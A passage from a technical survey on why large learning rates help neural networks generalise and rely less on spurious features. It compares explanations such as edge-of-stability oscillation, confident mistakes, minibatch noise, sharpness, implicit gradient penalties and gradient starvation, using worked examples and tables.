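Barsbey and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients to attribute the networks' outputs to individual pixels. It gradually changes a reference image into the real one and adds up how much each pixel affects the output along the way. In Double MNIST the core and spurious features occupy different pixels, so the attributions can be divided between them. In networks trained at larger learning rates, the core digit received a larger share. This is evidence of lower relative reliance on the spurious digit, but that digit's share can also fall because the core digit's contribution grows. Barsbey and colleagues did not run the more direct test of swapping the right-hand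 digit and counting how many predictions changed.

In Colored MNIST, shape and colour belong to the same pixels, so attributions can't separate them. Barsbey and colleagues instead measured how selectively each unit in the last hidden representation responded to one digit when colour was uninformative. The ResNet-18's average selectivity ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across learning rates and increased with accuracy.

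### Hidden shortcuts in ordinary photographs

Large learning rates also improve accuracy on ordinary test data, and Barsbey and colleagues argue that this is partly because larger rates reduce reliance on hidden spurious features. When they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, test accuracy rose with the learning rate. On the CIFAR datasets, they used a second network to separate objects from backgrounds, and found that the background received less of the attribution in networks trained at larger rates.

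Their example images are less convincing than this overall measurement. They chose test images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks but fewer than 25% of the low-rate networks classified correctly. On these images, the low-rate networks focused more on backgrounds, colours and textures, while the high-rate networks focused on the outlines of objects. But a network that misclassifies an image is likely to have focused on something other than the object, whatever the learning rate.

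The overall measurement has a similar weakness, because higher attribution to objects could be a result of better generalisation rather than its cause. A stronger test would be to replace the backgrounds of ordinary test photographs and check whether this removes the advantage of the larger learning rate.

*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us* (2024) found that a well-chosen large initial rate produced a sparse set of features, focused on those most relevant to the task. When the initial rate was too small, learning was spread across all the features at once and the network generalised poorly. On this account, networks trained at low rates fail because they use too many features, whereas under the feature-norm proposal they rely too heavily on a few large ones. Networks whose initial rate was too large also failed to extract meaningful patterns, so raising the rate helps only up to a point.

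### How could confident mistakes help?

Barsbey and colleagues offer an explanation based on the network's mistakes. Early in training, a network learns the shortcut and gets most bias-conflicting images wrong. A large learning rate makes the weights and logits grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these mistakes. Cross-entropy assigns a very high loss to confident mistakes, so the few bias-conflicting images dominate the total loss. The resulting updates reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut.

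Suppose there are two classes, and the shortcut agrees with the label on 90 of 100 images and conflicts with it on the other 10. The network uses only the shortcut, and gives the class the shortcut indicates a logit that is higher than the other class's by m. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) on each agreeing image and ln(1 + e^m) on each conflicting image. The table shows the conflicting images' share of the total loss and the size of each group's gradient with respect to m.

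| Margin m | Conflicting images' share of loss | Pull towards the shortcut (90 images) | Pull away from it (10 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 24.2 | 7.3 |
| 2.2 | 71% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 87% | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.6 | 9.9 |

At a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, the network assigns the shortcut a 90% probability of being right, which matches the training data. The pulls towards and away from the shortcut balance at this point. If the margin m starts at zero, gradient flow raises it to 2.2 and no further. A large step can raise it to 5, where the pull away from the shortcut is more than 16 times as strong as the pull towards it.

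Barsbey and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two groups' losses grows roughly exponentially as the logits scale up. In their experiments, the largest share of any batch's loss that came from bias-conflicting images correlated strongly with final test accuracy. The correlation is suggestive, but a high share of the loss doesn't by itself show that the network is moving away from the shortcut, because in the example the conflicting images already account for 71% of the loss when the pulls are equal.

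More direct evidence comes from following individual units in a fully connected network trained at a learning rate of 0.1. A unit's use of colour rose, then dropped abruptly when a large gradient arrived. Barsbey and colleagues presume that mistakes on bias-conflicting images caused these drops. They did not test this, for example by limiting how much each such image could contribute to an update and checking whether the large learning rate still helped.

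Pushing a network away from the shortcut doesn't ensure that it learns the core feature. It could fit the bias-conflicting images by memorising them individually, and Barsbey and colleagues suggest that networks trained at low learning rates do this while keeping the shortcut. Their second theoretical result, that the gradient acts far more strongly on the part of the network that uses the shortcut, assumes that the part using the core feature has already settled on a stable rule. It therefore doesn't explain how the network finds the core feature.

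### Is this the same mechanism as opposing signals?

In both explanations, a finite gradient step makes the network rely on a feature more than the training odds justify. The examples this hurts then have larger gradients than the others, which reduce that reliance. Rosenfeld and Risteski observe that gradient flow lacks this downweighting, and Barsbey and colleagues cite this as a reason to suspect that the learning rate matters.

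The two accounts differ on the effect of growth. In Rosenfeld and Risteski's account, the growing response to a feature is the problem, and large steps limit it. In Barsbey and colleagues' account, large steps make the weights and logits grow faster, and this growth reduces reliance on spurious features. If the spurious feature's norm were larger at a higher learning rate, that would count against the first account but fit the second.

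The explanations also depend on different properties of the loss. Overshooting at the edge of stability requires high curvature, while the push from confident mistakes requires a large gradient. If a network gives the wrong class a probability of 99%, the gradient on the logit is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, but the curvature is only about 0.01. Confident mistakes can therefore push a network away from a shortcut even when they add little to the sharpness. This doesn't require the sharpness to hover near 2/η, and a few large updates early in training may be enough.

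An experiment by Barsbey and colleagues fits this early correction particularly well. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, then lowered the rate to 0.001 at different points. About 1,000 steps at the larger rate gave almost all of the benefit. If continued oscillation were needed to suppress a feature, lowering the rate should have let the feature grow back and reduced test accuracy. Rosenfeld and Risteski could reply that the network had found better features by then, but in that case the continued growth of the old feature's norm would do little harm.

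### Random batches may matter more than oscillation

Barsbey and colleagues' low-rate runs are not gradient flow. As the learning rate approaches zero, the randomness of the batches averages out and training follows the gradient-flow path. But a rate of 0.001 may be too large for that, since it would have taken even Cohen and colleagues' full-batch VGG to the edge of stability. More importantly, a larger rate also amplifies the random variation between batches, which could explain the benefit.

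*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, illustrates how the random variation could help. In its example, some of the dogs in a training set are huskies in snow, and no other animal appears in snow. A batch without these huskies doesn't reinforce the link between snow and "dog", and a large enough step on such a batch can partly undo it. This explanation is incomplete, because a weight that responds only to snow has no gradient on a batch without snow. The step could weaken the link only through weights that respond to other features as well as snow.

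The same introduction describes a more general effect. When the learning rate is small but not negligible, stochastic gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were also penalising large gradients on each batch, with a strength proportional to the rate. For batches of b randomly drawn images, the average squared gradient is

‖∇L‖² + V/b

where ∇L is the gradient over the whole training set and V is the variance of the gradients of individual images. Full-batch training has no second term.

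In the shortcut example, this term still acts when the two groups are in balance. At a margin of 2.2, each agreeing image has a gradient of −0.1 on the logit and each conflicting one has a gradient of 0.9. The average over all 100 images is zero, so full-batch gradient descent feels no penalty. But the variance is 0.09, which adds 0.009 to the average squared gradient for batches of 10 and 0.0009 for batches of 100. A network can remove this penalty by using a feature that is right on every image, since each image's gradient then shrinks towards zero. (Memorising the conflicting images would also remove it.)

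Mirzaie and colleagues argue that this kind of implicit regularisation explains the gains from large learning rates. They found that models relied less on shortcuts when trained with larger learning rates and with smaller batches. They proved this effect in linear models and observed it in deep networks on several benchmarks. *The Silent Helper* (2025) similarly reports that larger rates and smaller batches raised accuracy on the worst-performing group, and that better overall generalisation did not fully account for the improvement.

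Barsbey and colleagues' own results support a role for batch size. When they varied the batch size for a ResNet-18 from 100 to 3, accuracy on Colored MNIST ranged from 68% to 90%. Varying the learning rate in the same set of experiments gave a range of 72% to 92%.

The strongest evidence against extending the feature-norm proposal to spurious features is the finding that full-batch gradient descent doesn't help. If oscillation makes networks rely less on these features, large full-batch steps should help too. The proof for linear models isn't conclusive, because a linear model with squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so its sharpness can't rise to 2/η and hover there. The decisive comparison would be between deep networks trained full-batch on data with a known shortcut, one at the edge of stability and the other well below it.

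### What changes when training leaves the edge of stability?

Kwag and colleagues made that kind of full-batch comparison with their car-and-truck classifier, but their data had no known shortcut. They halved the learning rate in one copy of the classifier and kept the other at the edge of stability. The two copies had trained identically until then, so only the learning rate could make them differ. The researchers repeated the experiment from five random starts.

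Kwag and colleagues tracked four groups of 50 training images: typical, boundary, mislabelled and atypical. The boundary images had both cars and trucks among their nearest neighbours. They made the atypical images by shifting typical ones away from the opposite class by three times the difference between the class averages, which sometimes pushed pixel values outside the valid range.

The table shows which groups the network learned faster at the edge of stability. Alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between a group's gradient and the sharpest direction of the loss, so 1 means they lie along the same line and 0 means they are perpendicular. The values are for squared error, soon after training reached the edge of stability.

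| Group | Alignment | Faster at the edge with squared error? | Faster at the edge with cross-entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 0.68 | Yes | No |
| Mislabelled | 0.47 | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary | 0.09 | No | No |
| Typical | 0.02 | No | No |

Self-stabilisation theory explains why some groups gain and others lose. At equal training times, the network at the edge of stability differs from the other network mainly because oscillation also pushes its weights towards lower sharpness. A group gains if this push reduces its loss. During progressive sharpening, reducing the average loss tends to increase sharpness, so the push slows progress on the training set as a whole, and the groups that gain are exceptions.

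Two controls tested what a group needs in order to gain. Moving the atypical images in random directions removed most of their advantage. It cut their influence on the sharpest direction about tenfold but hardly changed their distance from the class average. The images therefore had to be unusual in the same way to gain, not just far from the average.

The second control replaced squared error with cross-entropy. The atypical images' gradients still pointed along the sharpest direction, but they became tiny once the network classified those images confidently. Only the mislabelled images, which the network kept getting wrong, still had large gradients and gained from the edge of stability.

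### Does oscillation regularise?

A regulariser normally discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training set. Faster learning of mislabelled images is the opposite, since fitting a wrong label usually worsens predictions on new images. Kwag and colleagues describe the edge of stability as a bias that affects which examples the network learns, not merely as regularisation.

The same bias could reduce reliance on a spurious feature. If a network has learned to classify images with sky as planes, it treats a bird against the sky much like a mislabelled plane, confidently predicting a class that differs from the label. Under cross-entropy, both kinds of image keep large gradients. Learning the correctly labelled bird faster may lead the network to use features such as the beak, whereas learning the mislabelled plane teaches it an error.

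This suggests that large learning rates should help most when the examples that contradict a shortcut have correct labels, as they do in Barsbey and colleagues' artificial datasets. Adding wrong labels to Colored MNIST and varying the learning rate would test the idea.

Kwag and colleagues got mixed results on new images in a harder task, telling cats from dogs. Each result came from a single random start. When boundary images dominated the sharpest direction, the network at the edge did better on 50 boundary test images that had been altered slightly to cause mistakes. When the researchers exaggerated the atypical images further, so that those dominated instead, the network that had left the edge did better.

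The trade-off between groups may not carry over to tasks with more classes either. On small ImageNet images, training at the edge of stability helped atypical examples when there were two or three classes. With five or ten classes, every group did better after training left the edge. Kwag and colleagues suggest that with more classes, several directions of high curvature compete and no single group dominates. Rosenfeld and Risteski's CIFAR-10 networks had ten classes, although their opposing signals came from natural images rather than artificially exaggerated ones.

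### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If limiting sharpness reduces reliance on large, easy features, a method that lowers sharpness directly should help even without large steps. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method. Before each update, it temporarily moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

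w ← w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) found that SAM helps networks learn features that ordinary training neglects. They studied datasets with an easy and a hard feature, such as hair colour and gender in CelebA. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation, using data in which the two features were unrelated, and measured how well it recovered each feature. On CelebA, SAM reduced the error for the hard feature from 20.9% to 15.1%. Improvements on three other datasets were smaller, at about 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

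To find the cause, Springer and colleagues built a small network with separate units for an easy feature, which a straight line could classify, and a hard one shaped like a spiral. SAM's temporary move reduced the readout weight of the easy feature relative to that of the hard one. As a result, the update gave more weight to images that the easy feature already classified well but the hard one did not, and the effective learning rate rose for the hard feature and fell for the easy one. Each effect alone improved the hard feature, and together they matched the full benefit of SAM in this network.

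This shows a way to suppress well-learned features without oscillation, but SAM suppresses further learning of the easy feature rather than the feature itself. On CelebA, the error for the easy feature also fell, from 10.9% to 8.7%. A network that represents both features better does not necessarily rely less on the spurious one. In the Waterbirds experiment, the hard feature was the background, so SAM made the usual shortcut easier to recover from the network.

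Barsbey and colleagues later tested an adaptive version of SAM by measuring accuracy when the shortcut fails, which is closer to a measure of reliance. The table shows the range of results they got with a ResNet-18 by varying the strength of each method.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3% to 92.2% | 88.1% to 96.4% | 24.3% to 47.5% |
| Adaptive SAM | 68.7% to 91.0% | 85.7% to 95.8% | 26.3% to 34.1% |
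| Penalty on squared weights | 71.7% to 89.7% | 86.8% to 97.1% | 24.2% to 47.1% |

Adaptive SAM performed nearly as well as the best learning rate on the two digit datasets but much worse on MNIST-CIFAR. If lower sharpness were the whole explanation, a method designed to reduce it should have done better there.

Penalising squared weights worked about as well as using a large learning rate on all three datasets, and combining the two worked better still, reaching 94.3% on Colored MNIST. This fits poorly with Barsbey and colleagues' explanation, in which fast-growing weights produce confident mistakes that drive the network away from the shortcut. A penalty that holds the weights down should weaken that effect. The penalty may weaken it only after the early phase of training, when large steps matter most, or it may discourage shortcuts through a different mechanism. Barsbey and colleagues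 favour the second possibility, because the methods they compared changed the loss and the use of the shortcut in different ways during training.

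## What else about a very small learning rate could harm generalisation?

Lowering the learning rate reduces oscillation, but it also has other effects that could each make a network generalise worse, even if feature norms played no part. The network may be undertrained, the randomness of small batches averages out, training can settle where the loss is sharper, and the network's internal features may develop less.

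Matveev and colleagues used full-batch training and stopped every run at the same training loss, yet the runs that matched gradient flow never had the lowest test loss. Unfinished training and the lack of minibatch noise therefore can't explain the whole gap in test loss, although either may explain most of it in other experiments.

### Unfinished training

In Lee and Lee's learning-rate sweep, 200,000 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁷ gave a training time (learning rate times steps) of only 0.02, compared with nearly 15 for Cohen and colleagues' gradient-flow VGG. When Lee and Lee plotted 338 runs of a small network against training time instead of steps, the curves for low learning rates almost coincided, so the slowest networks had not found a different solution.

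Lee and Lee also show that the stated learning rate can be misleading. Many optimisers use momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update. In its common form, with a decay factor of 0.9, momentum makes the effective learning rate ten times the stated one. Two runs at the same stated rate can therefore differ tenfold in training time if only one uses momentum.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) includes a clear example of an unfinished run. It compares batch sizes for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, or passes through the training data. Every run with small random batches reached 100% training accuracy, but the full-batch run reached only 36.7%. The full-batch network had only 5,000 training images and took only 80 steps, one per epoch, so its test accuracy doesn't measure how well a fully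 trained full-batch network generalises.

If slow runs generalise worse only because they have not finished training, they should generalise as well as faster runs once they reach the same training loss. The feature-norm account predicts that they will still generalise worse, because the norms keep growing.

### Missing minibatch noise

The strength of minibatch noise, the random variation between batches, depends roughly on η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size.

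The batch-size comparison on CIFAR-10 somewhat supports the idea that noise helps. The learning rate rose with the batch size, so η/B was the same for batches of 128, 256 and 512, and test accuracy stayed between 84.3% and 84.7%. For batches of 32, η/B was twice as high and accuracy was 85.5%. The difference is small, and the runs with smaller batches also took more steps.

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proposed a mechanism that resembles over-reliance on an easy feature. In their model, the training data contain two kinds of pattern:

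- One follows a simple linear rule hidden in noise. The rule is easy to fit, but a network needs many examples to learn it accurately.
- The other consists of three nearby points in a row, where the middle point has the opposite label from the outer two. A few examples are enough to reveal this pattern, but no single straight boundary can separate the labels.

At a small learning rate, the network quickly memorises the three-point pattern. Examples that contain this pattern then have little loss left, so the network has to learn the linear rule mostly from the remaining examples, and generalises worse on it. At a large learning rate, noise in the weights blurs the difference between the three points. The network first learns the linear rule from all the examples that contain it, and learns the three-point pattern after the learning rate falls.

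Li, Wei and Ma found similar behaviour when they added a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 images. Networks with a small initial learning rate relied on the patch early and did worse on unaltered images, while those with a large one ignored it until the rate dropped. The harm comes from learning the patch first, which leaves the network less to gain from the rest of the image. Rosenfeld and Risteski note that opposing signals fit this model well, but the model doesn't require a feature to keep growing.

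In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues observed that large steps can make the weights jump from one side of a valley to the other, so that the loss stops falling for a while. During this time, random noise steers the network towards sparse representations, which use few features. The longer the large steps kept the loss from falling, the sparser the representations became. The jumps resemble those that Rosenfeld and Risteski describe, but here simplifying the network also requires noise.

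Large steps can also prevent memorisation without gradient noise. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) studies denoising score matching, which trains image generators by teaching a network to remove noise from images. A network that minimised the training loss exactly would reproduce its training images. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent can't settle at that solution above a certain learning rate, and that the same holds for gradient descent on the exact average loss, where the gradients have no variance. The proof depends on the curvature at the minimum and doesn't involve large features.

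If missing noise is the cause, adding suitable noise to training with very small steps should close the gap, and large steps shouldn't help in full-batch training. Matveev and colleagues found that large full-batch steps did improve ordinary test loss. But Mirzaie and colleagues found that such steps did not reduce reliance on spurious features, which is consistent with missing noise being the cause of that reliance. The poor generalisation of gradient flow and the reliance on spurious features may therefore have different causes.

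### Sharp minima

Gradient descent can't normally settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so a very small learning rate η allows it to end in much sharper places. The test loss has its minimum in a slightly different place from the training loss. Suppose the two minima are 0.1 apart along the sharpest direction. This raises the test loss by ½ × 20 × 0.1², or 0.1, if the sharpness is 20, and by 20 if the sharpness is 4,000.

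The idea that sharp minima generalise poorly dates from the 1990s. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing any prediction. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalises.

The explanation could still hold in a weaker form, with flatter networks generalising better among those that training reaches. Du and colleagues proved that gradient flow preserves the balance between layers, so training from a given starting point can't reach every rescaled copy of a network.

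The evidence for even this weaker version is mixed. Matveev and colleagues report that later studies found little correlation between sharpness and generalisation, even when using measures of sharpness that rescaling can't alter. In several cases the sharper networks generalised better. Where flat solutions do generalise well, the reason may be their simplicity. For example, Ding and colleagues showed in 2024 that the flattest solutions in matrix regression are close to those with the smallest nuclear norm, and minimising this norm favours simple matrices.

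*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) includes a case where lower sharpness did not accompany higher accuracy. It measures sharpness relative to how strongly the weights affect the network's predictions. On MNIST, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.05 reduced this sharpness from 73,102 to 168, and accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at 80.7% at a rate of 0.01 and fell to 60.9% at 0.1, although sharpness kept falling. The paper attributes this drop to the largest rate being too high for training to reach a good solution. Each result comes from a single run.

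### When does a limit on sharpness help?

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, asked which kinds of data make a limit on sharpness useful. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error. Suppose that hidden unit k has incoming weights wₖ and outgoing weight vₖ. Every network whose sharpness is at most 2/η satisfies

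Σ|vₖ|‖wₖ‖gₖ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

L is the training loss, R is the largest allowed length of an input, and gₖ depends on where the unit's boundary lies in the data. For a perfect fit, the right-hand side is 9.5 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,999.5 at 0.0005, so a larger learning rate restricts the network much more tightly.

The restriction depends heavily on gₖ, which includes the square of the share of training examples that activate the unit. That factor is 0.25 for a unit that half the examples activate, but 0.0001 for one that 1% activate. A network can therefore memorise examples with little restriction if it can give each one its own rarely active unit. Liang and colleagues describe data that allow this as easy to shatter.

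Data on the surface of a sphere are an extreme case, because a flat boundary can separate any single point from the rest. Liang and colleagues construct networks that fit such data perfectly, memorising any noise in the labels, while keeping their sharpness below 2/η. Individual examples are harder to isolate when the data lie in a few low-dimensional regions. For data of this kind, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test loss shrinks as the training set grows, at a rate that depends on the dimension of those regions and not on the number of input values.

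If this explains the learning-rate gap, rescaling every input to the same length, which places the data on a sphere, should reduce the benefit of large steps. The feature-norm account gives no obvious reason to expect this as long as the opposing signals remain. However, the formula gives only an upper limit. A looser limit at small learning rates doesn't mean that gradient flow exceeds the tighter limit that applies at large ones.

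The formula is also relevant to the feature-norm account. The product |vₖ|‖wₖ‖ tracks reliance on a unit more closely than the feature norm does, because it stays the same when the unit's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weight shrinks to match. A limit on this product would therefore be useful evidence that large steps reduce reliance on large features. But the limit is weakest for units that respond to few examples, and opposing signals are rare.

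Kwag and colleagues suggest that the benefit of flatness depends on which examples dominate the sharpest direction, which would be another reason why flatness helps in only some experiments. They measured natural images as well as ones they had altered. Before the edge of stability, a natural image's distance from its class average had almost no correlation with how closely its gradient followed the sharpest direction (−0.11). At the edge of stability, the correlation rose to 0.39. Unusual natural images can therefore also have a stronger influence on the sharpest direction, though the relationship is moderate.

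The sharp-minima explanation is compatible with feature-norm growth, since large steps may shrink the norms by lowering sharpness. The two explanations differ on what causes the harm. If it is sharpness itself, any method that flattens the loss around the final weights should help, but if it is reliance on large features, such a method should help only when it reduces that reliance.

### A penalty on large gradients

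Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, proposed that finite steps act like a penalty on steep parts of the loss. Over a short time η, gradient flow moves the weights by approximately

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L

where H is the Hessian. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the path. Gradient descent uses the gradient at the start for the whole step, so it moves by −η∇L alone. For a smooth path to end at the same point, it has to follow the gradient of a slightly different loss:

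L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same expression. In Barrett and Dherin's experiments, the penalty led training towards flat minima with low test error. Explicitly adding the penalty to the loss also regularised training.

A loss with a single weight and curvature S shows where the approximation works and where it fails. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum in one step.

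| Curvature | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/η | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 2/η | −1 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

At low curvature, the penalty corrects nearly all of gradient flow's error. At the threshold, gradient descent jumps back and forth without getting closer to the minimum, while the penalised flow goes almost straight to it. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network. Before the edge of stability, gradient flow already matched gradient descent well, and the penalty improved the match slightly. At the edge of stability, the flows with and without the penalty both moved further and further from gradient descent's path.

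They also question the evidence from explicit penalties. In 2022, Geiping and colleagues reported that penalising the squared gradient norm helped full-batch training generalise as well as training with small batches. But with an explicit penalty of strength τ/4, gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds

(√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ

With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, this lowers the limit from 200 to about 78, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiment the sharpness settled near the new value. The penalty may therefore have helped by strengthening the effect of oscillation. Cohen and colleagues expect the penalty would not help if training followed the penalised flow accurately, without oscillating, but have not tested this. They also think the penalty could matter more when training uses momentum.

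Later work has made the penalty easier to measure, but hasn't strengthened the link to generalisation. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) includes an experiment to recover the penalty's strength by comparing single full-batch steps with gradient flow over the same time, but it explicitly does not aim to retest Barrett and Dherin's findings on generalisation. Marion found that at the edge of stability, the squared gradient norm mostly reflects the oscillation, so a correlation there between gradient norm and test error could be due to the size of the oscillation.

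The penalty is proportional to the learning rate, so its effects should grow steadily from zero with no threshold. The feature-norm account predicts little change until training begins to oscillate. Matveev and colleagues' results fit the feature-norm prediction better, because the final sharpness and parameter norm hardly changed with the learning rate below η_c.

The penalty is also unlikely to limit feature norms. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so at the balance point in the sky example it is zero whether the feature norm is 10 or 100.

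### Poor conditioning early in training

A loss is poorly conditioned if it curves much more strongly in some directions than in others. Jastrzębski and colleagues reported in 2020 that a large initial learning rate leads to better conditioning later in training. Rosenfeld and Risteski say this is similar to the effect of oscillation on opposing signals.

Poor conditioning could make a network depend too heavily on whatever it learns fastest. If the loss has a curvature of 1,000 in the direction of one feature and 1 in the direction of another, gradient flow will have learned only about 0.5% of the second feature by the time it has learned 99% of the first. If the larger curvature were 20, it would have learned about 21% of the second by that point. The difference would be permanent if the first feature were enough to fit most of the training data, because little gradient would remain for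 learning the second. Otherwise, gradient flow would eventually learn both features, and poor conditioning would only delay learning.

In 2021, Jastrzębski and colleagues linked poor generalisation at small learning rates to early growth in the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to its weights. Penalising this growth improved generalisation. These studies mainly concern training with random batches, so they don't separate the effects of large steps and noise.

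More recent results also suggest that the early phase matters. Barsbey and colleagues found that about 1,000 steps at a large learning rate gave almost all of its benefit. In full-batch training, Kwag and colleagues found that halving the learning rate had a weaker effect when they did it well after the sharpness had levelled off, with the network reaching a similar outcome whether or not they halved it. Neither experiment shows that conditioning is the reason, since a network could also learn better features or unlearn a shortcut in the early phase.

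If early conditioning is the cause, a short period at a large learning rate should protect a network even if it then trains for a long time at a very small one. The feature-norm account predicts this only if the network finds a lasting replacement for the dominant feature during that period.

### Too little feature learning

A network can fit its training data while its weights move only slightly and its internal features barely change. In this lazy regime, the network behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the features change substantially. If very small steps kept networks in the lazy regime, this could explain poor generalisation on tasks that require new features.

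But small steps alone don't make training lazy. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues used gradient flow to train a wide two-layer ReLU network to imitate a narrower one, and produced both lazy training and feature learning by changing only the initial weights. Large initial weights in both layers led to lazy training. With smaller weights, the result depended on which layer started out larger. When the readout was larger, the network learned features rapidly and had the lowest test loss. When the first layer was larger, its units did not line up with those of the narrower network.

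Step size could matter through this balance. Gradient flow preserves the difference between the layers' squared weights, but large steps can reduce it. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* describes a two-weight model in which they can reduce it to at most about 2/η, where η is the step size. In Kunin and colleagues' linear networks, rapid feature learning requires balanced layers, so reducing the difference could help if it happened early enough. In ReLU networks it might hurt instead, because some imbalances speed up feature learning.

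More feature learning can also harm generalisation. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta et al., 2023) found that fully connected networks classify images better after lazy training than after feature learning. Networks that learn features tend to use only a few, which makes their predictions change more abruptly when an image is slightly deformed. Such deformations rarely change the correct label, so this sensitivity causes errors.

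In Petrini and colleagues' theory for data on a sphere, the test error for a very smooth target in ten dimensions falls as n^(−2.2) in the lazy regime and n^(−1.3) in the feature-learning regime, where n is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of about 170 in the lazy regime and 22 in the feature-learning regime. For rougher targets, the two regimes improve at the same rate. Petrini and colleagues note, however, that modern architectures benefit from learning features when they classify images.

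Matveev and colleagues' basic network was also fully connected and trained on images, so greater feature learning at large learning rates might contribute to the rise in test loss they sometimes saw there. This would explain why large steps can do harm, which the feature-norm account does not, but no experiment has tested it. Their networks also started from small weights, which makes it less likely that lazy training caused the worse generalisation in their gradient-flow runs.

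Strongly lazy training is hard to reconcile with feature-norm growth because it leaves the hidden representation almost unchanged. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw feature norms grow continuously at a very small learning rate. If lazy training were still the main problem, starting from smaller weights should improve generalisation without any change in the learning rate.

### Telling the explanations apart

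Several of these explanations could be true at once, so a single comparison between a large and a small learning rate can't identify the cause. A better experiment would start with a full-batch run at a very small learning rate, change one thing at a time, and compare the networks at the same training loss. The table shows which change should help under each explanation, what the feature-norm account predicts, and whether the two are compatible.

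| Explanation | What should close the gap | Feature-norm prediction | Compatible with norm growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished training | Training for longer | The gap remains | Yes, but growth would not be the cause |
| Missing minibatch noise | Adding noise to the updates | Large steps help without noise | Yes |
| Sharp minima | Lowering sharpness by any method that flattens the loss | Helps only if reliance on large features falls | Yes, lower sharpness may shrink the norms |
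| No gradient penalty | Adding the penalty without causing oscillation | Little or no benefit | Yes, but the penalty hardly limits norms |
| Poor early conditioning | A short early phase at a large rate | Reliance returns unless a better feature has replaced the old one | Yes |
| Too little feature learning | Smaller initial weights | Norms still grow and the gap remains | Not if training is strongly lazy |

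## Why do networks rely on spurious features at any learning rate?

Spurious features are often easier to learn than core features. Once a network has learned one, its loss is low on most training examples, and little gradient remains for learning anything else. This can happen at any learning rate, so it doesn't explain why networks trained with very small steps generalise worse. But it is an alternative to Rosenfeld and Risteski's broader conjecture that opposing signals explain why networks use spurious features at all.

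Versions of this idea differ on the role of norm growth. In some, a growing response to the spurious feature causes networks to over-rely on it. In others the growth is a side effect, and in one group the preference for small norms causes the over-reliance. Most of the proofs assume gradient flow or small steps. The evidence that networks also use shortcuts at larger learning rates comes from experiments. In Barsbey and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR tests, for example, networks misclassified more than half the test images even at the best learning rate.

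### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied how learning one feature can stop a network from learning another. Suppose that sky and shape both indicate the correct class for every training image, but the signal from the sky is three times as strong. A linear network gives them weights w₁ and w₂, which start at zero. The margin, by which the network favours the correct class, is m = 3w₁ + w₂. Under gradient flow on the logistic loss,

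dw₁/dt = 3(1 − p)

dw₂/dt = 1 − p

where p is the probability of the correct class. Both weights share the factor 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as p rises from 50% to 99%. When the sky makes the network confident, learning about shape therefore slows down too.

At time 10 the margin is about 4.6, of which 4.1 comes from the sky and only 0.46 from the shape. Without the sky, the shape's contribution would have reached 2.2 by then. On a test image where the sky indicates the wrong class, the margin is about −3.7, so the network makes a confident mistake.

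Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in very wide networks whose internal features hardly change, when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. They also found it in a small ReLU network trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. The network learned a curved boundary when no straight line could separate the groups, but used only the horizontal direction after a slight shift made a straight line sufficient. Longer training, weight decay, batch normalisation and a switch to Adam did not make it learn a curved boundary again.

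In this account, growth causes harm when it increases the contribution of a spurious feature, such as the sky, to the logits. A larger feature norm alone does not reduce the gradient available for learning other features, because smaller readout weights can cancel its effect on the logits.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that when the strongest features work equally well in training and testing, starvation can also protect a network from overfitting by making it ignore the weaker ones. Starvation therefore explains failures under distribution shift better than it explains gradient flow's higher loss on ordinary test data.

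### Penalising the logits

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logit. For one image the loss becomes

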